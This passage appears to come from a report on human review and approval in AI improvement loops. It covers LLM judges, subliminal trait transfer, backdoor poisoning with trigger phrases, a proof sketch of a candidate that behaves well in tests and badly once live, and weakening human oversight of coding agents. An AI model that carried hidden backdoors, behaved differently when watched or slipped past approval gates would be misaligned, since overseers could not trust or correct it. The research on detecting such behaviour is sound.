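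Correcting a judge is therefore not always better than ignoring it. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and calculated that using the same human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate for all seven. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help. A judge helps most when about half of all cases pass. The retailer's failures are rare, so its judge would have to be very accurate to save much human work.

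#### High agreement is not enough

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people and then use its scores uncorrected. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that, for many numerical scores, the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist is highest when agreement is almost perfect. A likely reason is that a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. With pass/fail verdicts the risk falls as agreement rises, but at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 it was still about 37 percent in the simulations, against the intended 5 percent.

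One of Arawjo's demonstrations resembles an improvement loop. A student rewrites the instructions of an AI interview coach to make its feedback plainer and shorter, and a judge scores both versions on 60 practice sessions. The judge tends to give longer replies higher scores, and it rates the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25, effectively a tie. The student then labels 15 sessions for each version without knowing which version wrote the feedback. Correcting the judge's scores with these labels puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Arawjo built the data with a true gain of 1.5 points, so the example shows that the method can recover a known answer. It doesn't show how often real judges make this mistake.

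The retailer should have people label replies from both the old and new versions, because the judge may be biased toward one of them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per version. That may be enough for ratings on a scale, but at a 2 percent failure rate, 30 conversations contain fewer than one failure on average.

Extra human labels are most useful where the judge is weak. In one of Kim's examples, a company wants the precision of 200 human reviews. It has 1,000 cases, and the judge predicts human ratings well for half of them and poorly for the other half. The design that needs the fewest reviews has people review 33 cases from the first half and 61 from the second. In the cases Kim calculated, though, the best design needs only about 13 percent fewer reviews than an even split, at most.

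### How to review a case

Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the judge's. Otherwise a company can't tell whether people agree with the judge because it is right or because they read its verdict first. CARE applies a similar rule to its inspecting model. The retailer should also put flagged and unflagged conversations in one queue without marking which were flagged. Once a reviewer has entered a verdict, the software can show the judge's reasons and allow a second verdict, keeping both. The changed verdicts then show where the judge found something the reviewer had missed.

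Hard cases are worth a second reviewer, who should not see the first one's verdict either. Double reading of 50 conversations takes five hours a month, and it also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 failures and the second finds 18, with 15 in common. The second reviewer found 15 of the first reviewer's 20, or 75 percent. If the second reviewer also found 75 percent of all failures, there are 18 / 0.75 = 24 in total. Together the reviewers found 23, so they missed about one. This estimate is probably too low, because a failure that is hard for one reviewer to spot tends to be hard for the other.

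The retailer can measure its reviewers more directly by planting errors. Someone adds 20 conversations with known failures to the queue, which adds two hours of reading. If the reviewers catch 16, their catch rate is 80 percent, with a wide interval of 56 to 94 percent. At that rate, the 120 failures they found among the flagged conversations would imply a true total of about 150. Planting faulty changes among the proposed ones would likewise measure the catch rate used in the rule for reviewing changes.

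Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch a refund far larger than the purchase price may still miss a refund for an item returned a day late. A few planted conversations should be correct, or a reviewer who marks every conversation as a failure would get a perfect score. The retailer also has to remove the planted cases afterward, so they don't enter its failure statistics or training data.

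Finally, developers should feed the reviewers' decisions back into the loop as regression tests and corrections to the judge. They still have to measure the judge on separate cases from those they use to correct it, and Arawjo counts even informal changes as cheating, such as rewording a prompt after looking through disagreements. A simple solution is to randomly assign each reviewed case, as it comes in, to either a set for improving the judge or a set for measuring it.

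### What reading samples cannot reveal

A reviewer sees only what is in the record. If the agent says a parcel will arrive on Friday and the delivery tool shows the same date, the conversation looks correct even if the carrier has lost the parcel. Later events, such as a second complaint or a disputed payment, would reveal the error. Reviewers also tend to miss patterns across many cases when reading, like the one site whose deviations the rating tool never marked as high.

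Training data can affect a model in ways that are invisible in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning (summarized in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. After training, the student named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers alone. In these experiments the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

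Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary sentences too. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase statements unrelated to animals, while a second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students became 19 points more likely to choose dolphins and 11 points more likely to choose eagles, but the result for owls was not statistically significant. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points, the opposite of what a reviewer reading those sentences would have expected.

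#### How far the effect reaches

The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied models whose weights are public and found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on, and only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large. It also depended on the system prompt. One model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of answers before training and 50 percent afterward, but only 13 percent when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. These findings offer companies only limited reassurance, because LoRA is common and a support agent may well keep the same system prompt in training and in use. Nief and colleagues also could not examine OpenAI's models, where the effect had been reliable, because the company doesn't disclose how its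 training service works.

Other research suggests that traits can pass between different models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which short written answers carried a bias from one family of models to another, and none of the defenses tested on the data reliably detected it. This matters for loops like Keeta's, which first trained a Gemma model on conversations from GPT-5.4, though nobody has reported a hidden trait there. Jürß and Liò could often identify the topic of the bias by comparing the whole dataset with answers from an unbiased model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 with a clean version of the model that wrote the data and 0.46 without one. No single answer revealed the bias, so a reviewer reading a sample would have had little evidence of it. Their test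 was also easier than a real one, because every example in a biased dataset came from the biased model.

Deleting the responsible examples is difficult. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, ranked training examples by their estimated influence on the trait. Removing the top-ranked examples worked for some models and animals but did almost nothing for others. Excluding individual tokens from training worked better, but the best version required comparison models with other traits. A company that doesn't know what it is looking for may not have those models. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that different traits pass from teacher to student by different routes. A tendency to flatter users passed to the student at about 63 percent of its original strength, and four kinds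 of audit failed to detect it. An audit designed for another route would have been falsely reassuring.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a partial defense, a method that looks for prompts that reveal a dataset's hidden effect before anyone trains on it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another partial defense, a preventive one that adds the instruction behind the trait to the training examples, but a company has to know the trait to use it.

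#### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can also plant training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents teaching them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary conversations would not have exposed the attack.

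Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. That fine-tuning is closer to what an improvement loop does when it trains on customer conversations. The 250 figure may not carry over, but it illustrates why reading random samples would help little. If a training file of a million conversations contained 250 poisoned ones, a sample of 300 would have a 7 percent chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it as poisoned.

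Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where training data came from and testing the model that generated it, since neither depends on spotting anything in the text. The retailer could also limit how many training examples come from any one customer account, so an attacker would need many accounts to plant 250 conversations.

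## Approving, testing and releasing a change

Once agents have drafted and tested a repair, someone has to decide whether it goes live. At the retailer, that person has half an hour per change and usually did not write it, so the loop has to give them a file they can check. The file for one invented change might look like this:

| What the approver needs | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| The exact edit | Adds to the prompt: "Count the return period from the delivery date, not the order date" |
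| The failure it addresses | The agent turns away customers whose parcels came late; 46 confirmed cases last month |
| Results on target cases | 40 cases: 18 fixed, no new errors |
| Results on unrelated cases | 260 cases: 2 fixed, 5 new errors |
| Run-to-run variation | A second run of the old prompt changed the verdict on 6 of the 260 unrelated cases |
| Known harms | Three of the five new errors accept returns of final-sale items |
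| A way back | Restoring the old prompt takes a minute, but refunds already paid stay paid |

An approver who saw only the net gain of 15 cases would miss the errors on final-sale returns. The edit changed seven unrelated verdicts, about as many as change without an edit, so some of the new errors may be noise. But three errors of the same kind could also be a side effect of the edit, and reading those three conversations is a good use of the half hour. The approver should read both the edit and the agent's description of it, since "clarifies the return period" could describe an edit that also deletes a line.

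### How Argonne tests an edit

Argonne's AskALCF team keeps similar records for changes to its diagnostic tool. The tool applies 28 ordered rules to decide whether a bad answer came from missing documentation, a failed search, poor instructions, the model or a broken tool. A checking agent then runs its own search of the documentation to check the diagnosis.

An edit starts when a scientist at the facility disagrees with a diagnosis, enters the right cause and explains why in writing. The label shows that the tool was wrong, and the explanation helps identify which rule or instruction to change. If the scientist leaves a case blank, the system records it as uncertain, not as agreement. A person then proposes one limited edit. Before running it, they name the target cases it should change and the control cases it should leave alone. Jiang and colleagues accept the edit only if the target cases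 improve and the controls stay stable.

They measured each edit against the fixed expert labels for 150 turns, keeping 52 of these out of sight while designing edits. Of 12 proposed edits, they accepted three and rejected nine:

| Version of the tool | Agrees on development cases (98) | Agrees on held-out cases (52) | Total (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| The checking agent may overrule seven of the rules | 80 | 37 | 117 |
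| Better tests of search results and follow-up questions | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules about follow-up questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

Most of the rejected edits were instructions for a judge to reach a different conclusion without any new evidence. The team also reverted a rubric revision after agreement fell from 72 to 66 percent.

In an earlier comparison, letting the checking agent overrule every rule did as well on held-out cases as the first accepted edit, which was more limited, and wrongly sent only one case to the documentation writers instead of five. The team chose the limited version because people can inspect its seven conditions and because it would do less damage if the checking agent got worse. An approver can reasonably weigh these factors, which selecting the highest score would ignore.

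The revised tool also reduced the share of turns it could not attribute to any cause, from 41.4 percent (900 of 2,174) to 14.2 percent (309). Most of the 900 had lacked a verdict on whether the search results were good enough, and the new version supplies one. It now rates 198 of those turns as healthy, so they may never have been failures. Experts labeled only 150 of the turns, so the drop does not show that the tool's conclusions are right. The edits also changed only the diagnosis and not the answers that users receive, and no documentation edit had gone live yet.

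### Separating an effect from noise

A language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Argonne's model service did not apply the setting that is supposed to prevent this. In two otherwise identical runs, the model wrote different search queries for all 78 test questions, which changed the diagnosis for 16 percent of turns. The team now saves and reuses the queries.

To measure the remaining noise, the team used a null edit, which changes the wording of an instruction but not its meaning. Two runs with a null edit changed 9 and 11 of 171 diagnoses. Only two diagnoses changed in both runs, so the team could not eliminate the noise by removing a few unstable cases.

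The null edits help show how much of the change in the table could be due to chance. The second and third accepted edits each raised agreement by three cases. If 9 or 11 diagnoses flipped at random, each as likely to become right as wrong, agreement would rise by three or more about a quarter of the time. The totals are therefore weak evidence for those two edits, and the argument for them depends on whether the cases named in advance changed as predicted.

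Noise also makes repairs look better than they are, because developers test them on cases that have already failed. Suppose an agent fails each of 100 cases half the time. A developer collects the 50 or so that failed, changes nothing and runs them again. About 25 now pass, which looks like a large improvement. Developers can avoid this error by comparing the new version with a fresh run of the old one, not with the run that supplied the failures.

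Argonne did this for a prompt edit meant to stop its assistant from asking needless follow-up questions. The team tested the edit on 288 user questions with two models:

| | Claude Opus 4.8: old prompt | Old prompt, second run | New prompt | GPT-5.6: old prompt | Old prompt, second run | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a follow-up question | 145 | 128 | 101 | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| Should have asked but didn't | 3 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 17 | 24 |

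With Claude, the new prompt removed an estimated 27 follow-up questions. There were 44 fewer than in the first run, but 17 of those also disappeared when the team reran the old prompt.

The assistant covers two supercomputers, and the second row shows that with the new prompt it more often answers without asking which one the user means. A count of follow-up questions would hide this harm. Jiang and colleagues found about four good changes for every bad one and left the decision to experts. That decision can't be made from statistics, because someone has to judge how much worse it is to give instructions for the wrong machine than to ask an unnecessary question. The edit also changed answers to control questions, which it should not have affected. The team would need to test a placebo prompt, with an equally large but irrelevant edit, to learn whether the effect came from the new instruction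 or from any change in wording.

The team did use a placebo when it tested a documentation repair. It wrote a page about AI coding assistants and inserted it directly into the model's input. The share of relevant facts that answers used rose from 7 to 20 percent. With the placebo, an unrelated page of the same length, the share was 6 percent. This shows that the missing content mattered. But the coding-assistant page was relevant to only four test questions, and inserting it by hand skipped the search that would have to find it in practice.

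### Reading the size of a gain

To judge whether a gain could be luck, an approver needs to know how many cases improved and how many got worse. Cases that stayed the same don't show which version is better. If a change had no real effect, each case with a different result would be as likely to improve as to get worse.

The file above has 20 fixes and 5 new errors. The chance that 25 coin tosses split at least this unevenly, in either direction, is

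**p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,5)] / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.004**

where C(25,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 25 cases. This is strong evidence of a real effect. A change with 45 fixes and 30 new errors has the same net gain of 15, but a p-value of about 0.1, so luck could easily explain it. A quick approximation is to divide the net gain by the square root of the number of changed cases, and to look for a result above about 2. Here the results are 15/√25 = 3 and 15/√75 ≈ 1.7.

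Argonne's agreement also rose by a net 15 cases, but Jiang and colleagues report the numbers of cases fixed and broken only for the first edit, which fixed nine and broke none (p ≈ 0.004). On the 52 held-out cases, agreement rose by five. Even if the changes there were five fixes and no new errors, the p-value would be about 0.06, so the held-out improvement is not conclusive. The labels add more uncertainty, because about two-thirds of the 150 turns have a label from only one expert.

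The p-value also doesn't account for how serious each error is. If the 20 fixes correct awkward wording and the 5 new errors are refunds paid to the wrong people, the approver should reject the change even though the improvement is statistically significant.

### When agents try many candidates

Agents can draft changes much faster than people, and an approver who sees only the best candidate may not know how many others failed. If twenty useless candidates are tested at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of candidates, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. A change with 20 fixes and 5 new errors would then fail, since its p-value is 0.004. The approval file should therefore include the number of attempts, because a result that is convincing for the only change tried is doubtful for the best of twenty.

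Another option is to retest any winner on fresh cases. A useless candidate has a 1 in 400 chance of passing two independent tests at the 5 percent level, so the chance that any of the twenty passes both is about 5 percent. This requires a second set of expert labels.

Retesting also gives a more accurate estimate of the gain. The change that scores best in many trials probably had some luck as well as merit, and the luck doesn't carry over to new tests. *Regimes* describes a run in which a repair raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the questions used to develop it, but by only 4 points on held-out questions. That loop accepted any candidate that did not lower the held-out score, so changes with no measurable effect could pass. Only two of its five repeated experiments showed a statistically significant gain on their own.

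### Releasing in stages

Even a well-tested change can fail with real users, so companies often release it to a small share of them first (a canary release). If the retailer sends 5 percent of its traffic to a new version for a day, the version handles about 167 conversations. A fault that affects every conversation would be obvious, but one that affects one in 1,000 would have only a 15 percent chance of appearing.

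After the canary, a live comparison, or A/B test, randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. The retailer might measure how many customers have to contact it again within a week. If it splits its traffic evenly, it needs about 14,000 conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 9 percent, by the usual approximation 16 × r(1 − r)/d², where r is the rate and d the difference. That takes eight or nine days. Sending only 5 percent of conversations to the new version limits the harm it can do, but the test then takes about six weeks.

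Two Chinese companies use agents to improve the systems that choose what users see, but give the agents different amounts of control over live tests. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Kuaishou, a short-video app. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the one at DASHEN, NetEase's app for gaming communities.

| | AgentX | AutoLR |
|---|---|---|
| What agents do | Propose ideas, write the code, run live tests and analyze the results | Propose ideas, write the code, train models, test them offline and package the best |
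| Who lets a change into a live test | A person approves the idea; agents then launch the test | Engineers choose among the finished packages |
| What stops a change | Instability in the canary release, or severe damage to a protected measure | Any protected measure that falls past its limit in offline tests |
| Who decides on full launch | A launch review | A launch review by people |

#### AgentX

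AgentX can change only settings on an approved list. After the canary release, it gives each test a verdict of keep, extend or discard. A change earns a "keep" only if it raises its main measure by a minimum amount, the rise is statistically significant, and no other measure worsens unacceptably. Severe declines in other measures block the change, while people review moderate declines and may allow them if the gain is large enough.

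In one case, agents tried to increase viewing time by promoting videos that people share, save or replay. The first live test showed a gain of 0.021 percent, too small to distinguish from noise, and a slight drop in active devices. The agents concluded that the formula was also promoting low-quality viral videos, so they added a quality threshold and adjusted the weight according to how active each user was. The second version raised viewing time by 0.071 percent without harming the protected measures. Only a very large app can detect a gain this small. If the standard deviation of viewing time across users is about equal to the mean, a simple comparison would need some 32 million users in each group.

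AgentX produced 374 ideas in three weeks. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for full launch. Lao and colleagues report that the 10 together raised time spent in the app by 0.561 percent and added more than 100 million yuan in annualized revenue. About 65 percent of the rejected ideas failed because another experiment was already using the same setting, so the low pass rate is weak evidence about their quality.

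The agents outperformed engineers by running more experiments. Only 2.7 percent of their ideas qualified for launch, compared with 5.1 percent for an engineer working by hand, but each AgentX worker ran 12 experiments at a time, compared with the engineer's 1.5. The company credits each worker with 3.7 times an engineer's weekly gain in app time. Some of that gain may be luck. If all 100 live tests had been of useless changes, a standard test at the 5 percent significance level would still have shown about two or three significant gains. The minimum-gain rule removes some of these false positives, but the winners' measured gains are probably still too high.

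In a separate study of new model designs, AgentX sent 22 candidates to live tests. Five did well, but only two of them were launchable after the launch review. Passing the review therefore seems to have required more than a positive test, though Lao and colleagues don't explain what held back the other three.

#### AutoLR

AutoLR completed 1,586 offline evaluations across two feeds. After NetEase moved routine attempts to cheaper language models, each attempt cost three to four yuan in model fees, not counting training and internal infrastructure. Nine launch reviews recorded gains in live use, and eight of them reported increases in viewing time of 1.0 to 1.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't say how many live tests failed, so the success rate of AutoLR's changes in live use is unknown.

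Zhang and colleagues also found a weakness in how AutoLR accepts changes before people see them. If a new version beats the current one by a set margin in a single offline run, it becomes the baseline for later experiments. AutoLR could adjust the margin for run-to-run noise, but this feature was off in the system they examined. A lucky run could therefore replace the baseline with a version that was no better, or worse. The recorded score would still go up, because the loop only keeps versions that score higher. They call this the "KEEP ratchet" and recommend a second run before any version becomes the baseline. They can't tell how much of AutoLR's apparent offline progress came from the ratchet. Since engineers still decide what enters live tests, the immediate effect is wasted search rather than a bad release.

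#### Whether a gain can make up for a harm

AutoLR's offline rule rejects any change that damages a protected measure too much, however large the gain elsewhere. AgentX combines several business measures into one score and has people review changes that do moderate damage, because rejecting changes over a single noisy measure would block many good ones. CARE's promotion rule averages its two measures, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other.

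*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines vetoes with penalties. Before a live test, it filters out strategies that violate critical deployment limits. After the test, it scores each result by its main gains minus a weighted penalty for damage to protected measures, and uses the score to choose the next settings. The paper reports a 4.829 percent rise in the value of goods sold through a short-video shopping service, with no protected measure falling. But under such a formula, a large enough gain can outweigh some damage, so whoever sets the penalty makes part of the approver's decision in advance. A veto suits harms that the company would never accept, such as revealing customers' addresses, while a penalty or a human decision suits ordinary trade-offs.

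### Could a test approve changes alone?

Some loops already use tests to approve changes. The loop in *Regimes* promotes repairs automatically. AgentX edits its own agents' instructions, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keeps the new version if an automated evaluator scores it sufficiently higher and it passes a safety check. Over five rounds, the score of the agent that writes ideas rose from 75 to 98 percent, but a model wrote new tasks and scoring rules for each round, so the two scores come from different tests. Comparing old and new instructions within a round is fairer, and it can stop bad edits. In one replay, a coding edit based on a wrong diagnosis cut the score from 3.67 to 1.80 out of 5, which AgentX's rule would reject.

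*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an automated gate could be fully reliable, accepting every real improvement and nothing else. It treats the agent as a program and the gate as another program that always finishes and answers "accept" or "reject." Its theorem states that no gate can do this for all possible programs.

The proof builds a candidate that defeats any given gate. Suppose the current program scores 0, and a program scores 1 only if it eventually stops and outputs 1. The candidate contains a copy of the gate, runs it on itself, and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

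- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It is no better than the current program, so the gate was wrong to accept it.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The proof also covers gates that make random choices, if they must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

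No gate can both accept every good change and reject every bad one. It can do either alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Requiring a mathematical proof that each change is an improvement also keeps out bad changes, but it rejects good changes that nobody can prove are improvements.

#### The bounded case

The impossibility result doesn't apply if the gate tests a limited number of candidates and runs each for a limited time. The gate can then try them all and pick one that scores higher within the limit, if there is one. The counterexample fails because the candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which would exceed the time limit. Company loops meet both conditions, since their tests have time limits and they try a finite number of changes, so the theorem doesn't imply that a retailer's regression tests must fail.

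But the bounded gate is correct only about the score it measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while true performance falls. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit. The test gives it 0, although its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another:

| Update | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Test score | True score |
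|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate misses the loss even though it reads the test score correctly and no program is manipulating it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. The retailer could have a similar problem if its tests stop when the conversation ends, because a change could shorten conversations while more customers have to come back a week later.

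#### Why the theorem does not favor human approvers

Moser and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always finishes with an answer. This does not make human approval reliable, since the theorem also does not apply to a gate that sometimes fails to answer.

The trick in the proof can also work against a human approver, because a candidate can find out what the approver decided without having a copy of the approver's mind. For example, a program could behave well in tests and badly once it detects that it is running in the live system. The approver would then be wrong to accept it, even if its test report was perfect. People also have limited time, so they can miss harms that take a long time to appear, just as a test with a time limit does.

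A person can add knowledge of something the test doesn't measure, or decide a trade-off that nobody settled in advance, as with Argonne's follow-up questions. If a type of change can't cause such a trade-off and is easy to reverse, the company can approve that type in advance and use a test to decide each case.

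## When human approval slows the loop or stops working

The retailer's reviewers can handle 200 changes a month, but agents can draft many more than that. If agents drafted 800, the reviewers would have only about 11 minutes for each instead of 45, even if they spent all 150 of their monthly hours on approvals. If they insisted on half an hour each, they would finish 300 a month and the queue would grow by 500. After three months, 1,500 changes would be waiting, which is five months of work at that rate. By the time a reviewer reached the last of them, many other edits would have gone live, so its test results would be from an outdated version of the agent.

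Waiting times grow well before the hours run out, because changes arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, the average wait is

**wait = review time × u / (1 − u)**

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews fill. Two hundred half-hour reviews fill two-thirds of the 150 hours, and a change waits one working hour on average. With 285 reviews, the reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time and the average wait is 9.5 working hours. A retailer that wants fast approvals therefore has to pay for some idle time.

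Unless human approval also gets faster, it limits the gain from faster agents, an effect engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a repair takes ten days from failure to release, including two for approval. If agents do everything else ten times faster, the other eight days shrink to 0.8 and the cycle takes 2.8 days. The whole loop is then only about 3.6 times faster, and approval takes up 71 percent of it. Even if agents needed no time at all, the loop would be only five times faster, whereas combining the tenfold speedup with a one-day approval would make it 5.6 times faster. Once a company has sped up its agents, most of the remaining delay is in human approval, and managers will want to shorten it.

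### What happened to review at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

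| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| All pull requests | 100 (index) | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 100 (index) | 150 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

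The load per reviewer doubled. People reviewed more in total, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 pull requests before, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65 in April 2026, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. The number that no person reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

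He and colleagues cannot attribute the whole increase in output to AI, because developers chose when to start using it. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in a developer's own output. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may see smaller gains. Reviewers still had to handle the extra pull requests, whatever caused them.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

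He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. The merge rate is weak evidence of review quality, because it would also stay flat or rise if reviewers stopped reading and approved everything.

Reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they happen after the earlier change is approved. They made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, whereas engineers would have had to undo more work if weaker review had let through many serious and obvious faults. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse.

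The revert figures don't capture every fault, because engineers revert only those that somebody notices and traces to a change. A security hole or code that is hard to maintain may not appear in the count for years. A flat revert rate can also hide growth in the number of faults that customers experience. Two percent of 1,000 changes is 20 reverts, but 2 percent of 3,100 is 62. At this company, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, on the estimates at April 2026 usage. The paper also found that pull requests labeled as AI-written were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means that developers seldom used AI to undo changes, and it doesn't measure how often anyone had to undo an AI-written change.

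Flat rates also can't show whether the lost human reviews mattered. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the human reviews may never have caught much, or faults may have gone unnoticed. The first two would be reasons to drop more human reviews, and the third would be a reason to restore them. A company could find out by sending a random sample of low-risk changes to human review and comparing later incidents from those changes with incidents from the other low-risk changes.

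### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic suggests that many users click "approve" out of habit.

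They may, but the rate alone can't establish it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. One reviewer reads everything and another rejects 30 requests at random:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 20 of 20 | about 1 of 20 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 10 of 980 | about 29 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Neither does an approval without a comment, because a good change may not need a comment.

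Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This shows that the same kind of users will object when they see a reason to. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command, and rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a revision.

#### Experiments with known errors

A test with a known error is much stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it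 appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The catch rate is too low to be luck, but it may not apply fully to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If it didn't, the testers who went through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest anyway. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. In the company's earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the automated check missed 17 percent, or about nine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

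A medical experiment found a similar effect among experts. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. This supports having reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the AI's suggestion.

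These experiments concern single actions and single images. Someone who spends half an hour on a file about one change may do better, and the rejection rate for plans gives some reason to hope so. But at 800 changes a month, the retailer's approver would spend the day making the kind of quick decisions the testers got wrong. People also switch off approval requests they find tiresome. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled.

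### The case for less review

Some developers have concluded that people should stop reading most changes. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's Codex wrote about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review is optional, and agents do almost all the reviewing. The engineers set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check outcomes. Automated tests enforce the structure of the code, for example by blocking a component from using parts of the program it shouldn't depend on.

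The case rests on how little time engineers have to review code. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At the average size, that is about 2,300 lines a day for each engineer, which would take almost six hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can check, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." The cost rule for reviews supports the same conclusion if a mistake does little harm and an agent can fix it within an hour.

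Lopopolo's evidence is that the product works and has had hundreds of internal users, some of them daily. The team estimates that building it took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. But Lopopolo gives no defect rate, and nobody built the same product with ordinary review for comparison. The team also lost some of the saved time at first, because it spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that the agents had copied from one part of the program to another. Agents now do most of that cleaning, following rules the engineers wrote. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

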